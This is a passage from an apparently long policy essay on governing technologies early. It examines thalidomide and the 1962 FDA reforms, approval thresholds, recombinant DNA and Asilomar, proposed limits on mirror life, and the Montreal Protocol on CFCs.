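The American company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 for approval to sell thalidomide. Supervisors at the agency expected a sleeping pill to be an easy review, so they assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had arrived the month before. In recollections that the FDA publishes, Kelsey describes a procedure that favoured the company. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic. To prevent this, reviewers had to list specific deficiencies, and the company could then answer them and resubmit.

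All three reviewers found flaws. The chemist, who had trained in Germany, noticed mistakes in the translated documents. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival after large doses was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey thought that most of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. A simple sleeping pill should not damage nerves, so she asked Merrell for more proof of safety. In May she wrote that the company had not been forthright about the evidence.

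The nerve damage then led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that newborns could not clear certain drugs from their bodies, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinized some baby girls. If thalidomide injured adults within a few months, a foetus exposed for up to nine months might suffer too. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. But the nerve damage still worried Kelsey more, and she wasn't thinking of missing limbs. When Merrell told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug because of birth defects, she was, by her own account, "very surprised".

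The FDA had not rejected thalidomide by then, although popular accounts often say it had. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, argues that the agency would probably have approved it eventually. Kelsey's recollections give this some support, since Merrell had agreed to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy and was still arguing with the agency over the details. A warning would have prevented only some of the harm, because the drug does its damage before many women know they are pregnant.

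### The samples that escaped the rule

The law required approval for sale but only lightly regulated testing. Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty doctors who were studying the drug, but it had supplied more than 1,000. It told many of them that approval was close and that they did not need to worry much about records. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that doctors gave 2.5 million tablets to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant.

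After the German withdrawal, Merrell warned only the doctors on its short list and did not warn the others until early 1962. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that thousands of Americans were still taking the drug that July.

Kelsey recalled about 17 affected American babies, ten of them linked to the samples and at least seven to tablets from abroad. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all 17 to the samples. The true number is probably higher, as Kelsey acknowledged, because records were poor and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths. The total would still have to be many times higher to approach the toll of a year of open sale.

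### Whether early control needs knowledge of the harm

Collingridge argued that people cannot control a technology early because they do not yet know what harm it will do. The American delay is a counterexample, since it prevented a harm that Kelsey, the reviewer, had not foreseen. She only had to recognize that the evidence of safety was poor, which is much easier than predicting a particular birth defect. Requiring approval before sale lets a reviewer delay a drug for that reason, because the seller has the burden of proof. Proposals for licensing AI models would copy this arrangement.

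Reviewing a drug before sale still required some knowledge. Kelsey knew what a good clinical study looked like, and recent experience with other drugs had taught her to ask about pregnancy. An agency facing a new kind of product would lack such standards. The preface to Kirk's German study of the disaster attributes the American escape to stricter law together with a central agency and a careful reviewer, and Canada's experience suggests that the law alone would not have been enough.

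The delay also worked because other countries were already selling the drug. Kelsey's objections gained 14 months, during which German and Australian doctors found the evidence in patients who had taken it. If every country had held thalidomide back, nobody would have seen the birth defects, and regulators would have had to rely on better animal tests to reveal the danger. Those tests could easily have missed it, because reactions to thalidomide vary by species and strain. The American result therefore overstates what the same rule would achieve if all countries adopted it.

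A country that keeps a product out can help others by showing what happens without it, but false information spoiled that comparison for thalidomide. Kelsey recounts that a German doctor, Weicker, suspected a link between the drug and deformities and asked American hospitals whether they had seen similar cases. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the near absence of cases there seemed to be evidence against a link.

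### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on drugs that were expensive and of doubtful value, but his bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide, and Congress soon passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, and Kelsey describe the main changes:

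- A company had to prove that a new drug was effective for its claimed use, as well as safe.
- Approval no longer came automatically when a deadline passed.
- Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA its earlier results and its plan for the trials, which the agency could change or stop.
- Patients had to consent to taking an unapproved drug. Many women who received thalidomide samples had not known that it was experimental.

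Regulations in 1963 added duties to keep good records and to report alarming side effects immediately.

The best-known of these changes, the requirement to prove effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The controls on testing and the consent rule were much more relevant, because they addressed how the drug had reached American patients. West Germany took far longer to change its rules, and its licensing system came into force only in 1978, according to BfArM.

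### What the stricter rules cost

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year in the United States in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To find out how much of this fall was due to the law, Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. His model assumes that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on prescriptions and spending on doctors, and that each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have. He estimated from 1948–62 data that they closed about two thirds of the gap each year.

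Projected past 1962, the model gives 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He valued the lost drugs by what consumers would have gained from them and subtracted the money the law saved people from wasting on ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion using experts' ratings of drugs instead of market demand.

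The FDA and others objected that easy discoveries were running out anyway. The annual number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that earlier fall to market conditions, but his model rests on only 15 yearly observations. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because a worldwide shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

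Development also became slower and more expensive. By 1976 a new drug cost $24 million, 10 to 20 times the figure of the early 1960s, according to a history from the Cato Institute, and critics began to speak of a "drug lag". Officials gave studies of whether approval had become too strict an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to a 1977 essay on the institute's site.

Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 tightening, though his figure is often taken as the cost of requiring any approval before sale. The safety review that delayed thalidomide had existed since 1938. By the late 1950s, reviews took about seven months and companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year. Peltzman also left the effect on drug safety out of the article, so his figure doesn't count any disasters that the new controls on testing prevented. The record suggests that the basic safety check was cheap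 and that the requirements added in 1962 cost a good deal more.

Delay does the most harm when a disease is killing people and the drug works. *Peltzman Revisited* applies the same kind of reasoning to the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 and finds unprecedented net benefits. Nobody was in similar danger for lack of another sedative in 1960, so Kelsey's caution did little harm.

### How strict an approval standard should be

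A regulator can approve a useless drug or reject a good one, and a stricter standard makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Under the usual standard for a trial, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat looked for the standard that would do patients the least total harm. They used a Bayesian analysis, starting with a probability that the drug works and then weighing each error by its likelihood and the harm it would do. The decision rule for early control uses the same logic.

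Suppose 1,000 drugs for a deadly disease reach their final trials, and half of them work. Under the usual standard, with trials that detect 80 percent of good drugs, regulators approve about 12 useless drugs and reject 100 good ones. If approving a useless drug counts as one unit of loss and rejecting a good one counts as four, the total loss is about 412 units. If regulators instead accept an 18 percent chance of approving a useless drug, they approve 90 useless drugs but reject about 15 good ones, and the loss falls to roughly 150. No other threshold does noticeably better in this example. For a mild disease, where approving a useless drug might be ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best threshold is about 1.3 percent.

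Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat set the weights using data on the death and disability that each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, they estimated the best threshold at roughly 24 to 28 percent, about ten times the usual one. Their estimate for prostate cancer was a little over 1 percent, which meant the usual standard was too lax for that disease. By the same reasoning, a sleeping pill called for a strict standard.

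One weakness of this approach is that a looser standard may attract worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers companies' incentives and assumes that final trials cost $50 million. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, a company that knew its drug was useless would gamble on a trial only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At 25 percent, that figure would fall to $200 million. The paper still recommends a looser threshold in one case it examines, and it notes that lawsuits, insurers and reputational damage also deter bad drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the share of useless drugs among those approved depends on companies' tolerance for risk.

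### Faster approval and later proof

Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company may sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, if it then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 such approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020, counting each use of a drug separately.

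By late 2024 the FDA had judged the benefit confirmed for 51 of the 90 (57 percent) and converted them to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 still awaited confirmation. Only 27 of the 90 (30 percent) had been shown to lengthen patients' lives. Another 30 showed no survival benefit, and the effect of the remaining 33 on survival was unknown. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that 33 percent of 102 confirmatory trials showed a gain in survival. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 trials that reported on it.

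Counting approvals understates the benefit because some of the best drugs reached many people. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, a total of 76,164 extra years of life, or about five months each on average. Three approvals accounted for more than two thirds of the total, and four appear to have shortened lives. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. In their model, Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where survival data were missing, so the true benefit may be somewhat larger.

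Accelerated approval resembles the gradual expansion that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, since it allows use while evidence accumulates, but its follow-up is weak. Breast cancer drugs without a survival benefit kept their provisional status for 36 months on average, compared with 16 months for drugs with a survival benefit, so the less useful drugs had longer to reach patients. In 2020, about a quarter of the Medicare patients with early access were taking drugs for uses that companies later withdrew.

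Better trial methods could reduce the need to choose between speed and proof. In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can use outside data and stop early when the answer is clear. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) says these trials can need fewer patients or less time, but that the FDA expects companies to do more work beforehand to show that the design is sound.

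## Recombinant DNA: limits set at the research stage

Scientists set limits on recombinant DNA when only a few laboratories could make it and nobody had a product to sell, a much earlier stage than when reviewers judged thalidomide as a finished drug. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the added genes each time it divides and can sometimes use them to make a protein. Companies later produced human insulin this way, and related methods led to commercial crops. In this case, early governance means control at the research stage, counting from the first experiments in 1972 and 1973.

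### What scientists feared

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining other DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected because he worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium that biologists grow in most laboratories. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned microbiologists' safety habits.

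By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president passed the request to Berg. Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, responded with a letter in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) warned that *E. coli* might pass new genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease, and that the genes might then spread among people, animals and plants.

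"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For work with other animal DNA, it asked only for careful thought. The pause was therefore narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that people often describe. The paper acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The pause was voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine reports that every laboratory observed it.

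### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The pause lasted until an international conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. On the last day, participants voted by show of hands on a draft the organisers had written the night before. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead if laboratories kept the organisms contained.

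*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, on a scale from minimal to high. Laboratories should use both biological barriers, meaning bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory, and physical ones, such as safety cabinets and filtered air. The organisers considered some experiments too dangerous for any facility then available, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change with the evidence, and they acknowledged that many hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

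The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a physical and a biological level of containment. The lowest physical level, P1, required only standard laboratory practice. P3 required negative air pressure, which kept air flowing into the laboratory, and P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. The biological levels ran from EK1, which used *E. coli* K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain that seldom settles in the human bowel, to EK3, which used a weakened strain that researchers had tested by feeding it to animals.

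At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. But a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might survive a spill. The guidelines therefore combined physical and biological barriers, so that a spill would matter only if both failed.

In the 1970s, members of Congress proposed several laws to control the research, but none passed. The NIH enforced the guidelines through its power to withhold grants. The guidelines later became binding on every institution that received any federal money, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

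### The risk experiments and the looser rules

When the NIH issued the guidelines, nobody had shown whether the experiments could produce a dangerous organism. Over the next few years, researchers tested some of the feared events directly. Volunteers swallowed K-12 bacteria, which usually disappeared from the gut within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a strain that could cause an epidemic.

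In the best-known test, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli*. They worked under maximum containment and chose a virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small hazard should have shown up. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some purified preparations of the DNA did infect mice, though far less readily than the natural virus. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that stretches of unrelated sequence interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to work in a bacterium than people had feared.

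These results covered only a feeble strain and a few kinds of DNA. Critics pointed out that the Falmouth meeting had mainly considered epidemics, which left open whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or make a laboratory worker ill. They also saw the infections from purified DNA as evidence of some hazard. Even so, the tests could have produced the opposite results, and they were far better evidence than anyone had in 1974.

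The NIH issued a major revision of its guidelines in December 1978 and amended them about every three months after that. It lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted others altogether. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people by then thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

### Did the controls work, was the hazard small, or was the world lucky?

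Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments that worried Berg and the other signers. The controls may have prevented one, the hazard may always have been small, or the world may have been lucky. Apart from the lack of a known outbreak, the evidence we should expect to find depends on which explanation is true.

| Explanation | After the rules loosened | Tests of the feared organisms | Accidental escapes |
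|---|---|---|---|
| The controls prevented harm | Harm appears as containment falls | Some prove dangerous | Barriers stop dangerous organisms |
| The hazard was small | Still no harm | They prove harmless | Organisms escape and nothing follows |
| The world was lucky | Perhaps no harm for a long time | A few prove dangerous | Dangerous organisms escape but happen not to spread |

The relaxation of the controls is the most useful evidence, because it removed much of the protection while the number of experiments grew enormously. If the controls on routine work had been preventing frequent outbreaks, some should have appeared in the 1980s. Their absence, together with the risk experiments, is strong evidence that routine work with weakened *E. coli* was never very dangerous.

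A clean record is much weaker evidence against rare disasters than against frequent ones. Suppose a scientist in 1979 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that routine experiments are dangerous, meaning that one in 10,000 would start an outbreak under ordinary precautions. If 30,000 experiments then pass without an outbreak, that probability should fall to about half a percent. But if "dangerous" means one outbreak per million experiments, the same record lowers it only to 9.7 percent. Records of escapes would provide some of the missing evidence, but laboratories have little reason to track seemingly harmless bacteria that go down a drain.

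The record also covers only the experiments for which the NIH relaxed its rules. Work with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes stayed under tighter control, so containment may well have helped keep it safe. Genetic engineering can accidentally make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for pest mice reported that their altered virus killed even some vaccinated animals. The virus does not infect people, but the result surprised specialists.

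For routine experiments, then, the early controls were largely a false positive, but imposing them was probably still reasonable. The complete pause lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, and bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. Strict containment set back tumour virus research more, delaying some of it for years. But the rules included a procedure for loosening them, and under the decision rule for early control, a measure that regulators can easily lift is worth imposing on weaker evidence. Berg was less sure. When asked on television in March 1977 whether speaking out had been right, he said it had been "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

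### Who was in the room

The Asilomar organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, experts on its hazards, and others the session chairs chose. Many of those who voted to resume the work therefore stood to gain from it. Science for the People, a group of left-wing American scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that scientists could not regulate themselves and that technicians, students and cleaners, who would face the risks first, should have a say. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that scientists had made public policy in private.

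Critics also objected to the agenda. One session dealt with law and ethics, but the National Academies note that the discussion centred on scientific issues, even though some people had asked whether scientists or the public should decide. The conference did not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of humans. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a more basic objection. He argued that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has spread, and questioned whether anyone had the right to take that risk for the sake of research.

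Berg answered that the neglected applications were still far off and that the conference had to settle the safety question scientists had raised. The organisers could also point to the 21 journalists in the room, although they wanted to archive the audio recordings and forbid copying. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credit the conference with opening an era of public discussion of science policy.

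Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest how a wider group might have decided. In 1976 the city council halted some of Harvard's planned experiments and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. A more representative conference might well have reached much the same answer on containment. But the panel, like the conference, was asked about safety, so its verdict doesn't answer critics who thought the scientists had left out the most important questions.

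### Why control was possible, and what has changed

Collingridge's dilemma was weak here because little depended on the technology yet. No factory would close if the experiments stopped. The 1974 letter mentioned only "several groups" that planned to make recombinant DNA from new sources, and the scientists involved met at the same conferences and read the same journals. Laboratories also relied on one another for enzymes and bacterial strains, so a scientist who ignored the pause risked losing colleagues' help as well as their respect.

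The rules had force because the NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects, and scientists were already used to guidance from its committees. Scientists also had a selfish reason to comply. Some at Asilomar thought the dangers were real, while others, according to the National Academies, simply preferred their own rules to outside regulation.

Private funding soon weakened this arrangement. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and a company without federal grants could not be penalized by losing them. Most companies complied anyway, perhaps because they feared that an accident would bring legislation. The gap in the law remains fifty years later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for several kinds of dangerous research. Universities that take federal grants must also report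 such work when someone else pays for it, and violators can lose life sciences funding for up to five years. But the policy only strongly encourages laboratories without federal money to comply, and it acknowledges that stopping such research there would take an act of Congress.

Cheaper tools have also made it harder to know who is doing which experiments. In 1974 many researchers purified their own enzymes, and the work demanded rare skills. Today a small company can order custom-made DNA by post. Suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, which creates a new point of control, but the American screening rules again depend on grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend them to all buyers. A pause as complete as the one in 1974 would be hard to achieve for any experiment that an ordinary laboratory can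 perform, but it remains more plausible for projects that need years of expensive work by specialists.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a project of that kind. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from one form and their DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, estimates that one could be made in 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that making one would take a great deal of time and money.

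In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror infection. The viruses and other organisms that control ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil and water. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project, much as Berg had put off his own experiment.

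In slides for the National Academies, the group proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, given what scientists now know, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue. These molecules resist breakdown in the body, so drugs made from them may last longer. The group saw few benefits that would require a living mirror organism, and it judged that countermeasures would probably not prevent widespread harm. It also suggested considering controls on the technologies that lead towards mirror life.

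The warning has attracted wide support. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote it, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the world. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that Glass has called for laws against creating mirror organisms and that the Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, will not pay for work to create them. It also reports that more than 150 experts, about as many as attended Asilomar, met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks.

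The disagreement is mostly about how much to restrict and when. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting that research while mirror organisms remain a distant prospect. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, also notes that some scientists consider a ban premature. They have a point about the molecules, since a rule that restricted research early enough to make mirror life impossible might also block useful drugs.

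Asilomar's method would not transfer easily to mirror life. In the 1970s researchers could build the organism they feared, test it under containment and loosen the rules if it proved harmless. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of adaptive control offers little protection against mirror life, because there would be few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to contain the first organism once it was created. Researchers can still learn from mirror molecules, for example by testing how immune cells respond to them, but that evidence will always be indirect.

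The decision rule shows why a ban on the organism appeals even to people who doubt the worst predictions. If late damage in the original example were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for acting early would drop from 8 percent to about 0.1 percent. Wildavsky would have objected that anyone can justify any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. Mirror life is a better case than most because the warning describes a specific way the harm would occur, and because giving up the organism sacrifices little if research on the molecules continues. The second advantage shrinks as the restrictions extend further into that research.

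By late 2026 governments had decided very little about mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating them. It does not mention mirror molecules, and it does not restrict purely computational work unless that work involves certain foreign institutions. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in September that no government had yet banned the research by law.

The American rule is also part of a much broader and more disputed policy on pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter control, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict. The NIH had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports similar objections from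 the American Society for Microbiology, which fears the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. A narrow rule on mirror organisms would avoid most of these complaints.

American funding rules cannot stop a laboratory in another country. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, above all China, on shared assessments of the risk, and to promise never to develop mirror life. The July policy makes that cooperation harder because it also forbids federal funding for life sciences research in China.

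## CFCs and the ozone layer: limiting damage that accumulates

National rules work even less well against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than against foreign laboratories, because these gases spread throughout the atmosphere wherever they are released. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after half a century of use. The treaty still came early enough to prevent most of the damage that CFCs could have done.

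### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage plants. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years the air carries them up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in a cycle:

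Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The reactions that destroy ozone leave chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound. Bromine, from the halons in fire extinguishers, destroys ozone in the same way and is far more destructive per atom.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica because of its weather. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there in winter and spring. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds back into destructive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks. The "hole" is this region of severe thinning, which forms each year and closes when the vortex breaks up.

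### The arithmetic of stock damage

CFC-11, used mainly in foam, stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average, and the refrigerant CFC-12 stays for about 100. This makes ozone depletion a form of stock damage, meaning harm that depends on how much of a substance has accumulated and so continues after releases stop. Asbestos deaths also continue after a ban, but only among people who have already breathed the dust, whereas CFCs from a 1970s spray can still expose people born decades later to extra ultraviolet radiation.

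Suppose the world releases one unit a year of a gas with a lifetime of 100 years, so that about a hundredth of the stock breaks down each year. After 50 years the stock is about 40 units. If every country then stops, 24 units remain after another 50 years. If they only halve their releases, the stock keeps rising, to about 44 units, because half a unit a year exceeds the 0.4 units that break down. They would have to cut releases by 60 percent just to hold the stock steady.

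Delay has a lasting but limited effect in this example. If the countries had stopped in year 40 instead of year 50, about 18 units would remain in year 100 instead of 24. Waiting ten years therefore leaves a third more gas in the air half a century later, though the difference gradually fades.

### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any loss. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025).

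The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, and the European Community made a smaller cut. These governments acted on laboratory chemistry and models, but the precaution cost little because pump sprays and other propellants were already available and many consumers had stopped buying CFC sprays. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. By 1987, growing use in cooling, foam and electronics had brought production back to roughly the 1974 level.

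Supporters of waiting had some evidence. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 percent, so the danger seemed to be shrinking as the science improved. Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The models had not predicted this loss because they left out reactions on polar clouds.

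Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, shortly before that report. It committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused the hole. They settled on chlorine only as the negotiations ended and in the months that followed.

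Halving CFC production was not enough to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, as the example above suggests. Governments therefore agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010. These later revisions deserve much of the credit that people give the 1987 treaty.

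### Late for the market, early for the damage

Controls on CFCs came decades after the chemicals entered wide use and 13 years after the first credible warning. They were early only in the sense that most of the possible damage had not yet happened. Average global ozone loss peaked at about 5 percent in the early 1990s, a small fraction of the loss modeled for a world that never restricted CFCs.

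While use is growing, almost any date is early in the sense that most of the damage still lies ahead. If releases rise by 3 percent a year, they double about every 23 years, and each doubling period adds roughly as much as all the earlier years combined.

The Montreal Protocol averted a catastrophe, but the delay before it still did long-lasting harm. Scientists measure recovery against 1980 because the ozone hole became obvious only after that. A rapid worldwide phase-out after the 1974 warning would probably have kept chlorine close to its 1980 level, and might have prevented the hole altogether. Instead, people will live with a yearly Antarctic hole for about 80 years.

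### Models of the world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) gives the best-known estimate of what the controls prevented. The study used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds affect one another. These links matter because losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its winds, which affects how much ozone survives. An earlier simulation with fixed winds had to stop at 10 percent ozone loss because its results were not credible beyond that point.

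Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 percent a year from 1974. They compared it with simulations of the actual past and the expected future, and with one in which chlorine stayed at its 1960 level. In the simulation of unchecked growth, 17 percent of the ozone layer is gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses last all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

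CFC production was no higher in 1987 than in 1974. Growth of 3 percent a year, the rate assumed in the simulation, would have raised it by almost half, even though that rate is far below the 12 to 17 percent a year recorded before 1974. The simulation leaves out the 1974 warning as well as the treaty, so it measures the combined effect of the research, the consumers who gave up spray cans, the aerosol bans and the Montreal Protocol.

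The date when chlorine reaches a given level depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Chlorine in the upper stratosphere reaches nine parts per billion in about 2019 in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, but in about 2002 in an earlier study that assumed growth of about 7 percent. A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate matters even more in later decades. It treats all the chemicals as one gas with a lifetime of 100 years and counts only releases since 1974.

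| Growth in releases per year | Stock in 2020 (1974 release = 1) | Stock in 2065 (1974 release = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 60 |
| 1% | 48 | 104 |
| 3% | 83 | 362 |
| 5% | 150 | 1,435 |

With no growth, the stock in 2065 is still smaller than the stock that 3 percent growth produces by 2020, when the full model shows an ozone loss of 17 percent. With 1 percent growth, it is only somewhat larger. A loss of two thirds therefore requires nine decades of compound growth. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how far CFC use would have risen, and they offer the simulation partly as a range of chlorine levels for readers to choose from. The simulation is more dependable on how a given amount of chlorine affects ozone than on when chlorine would reach that amount.

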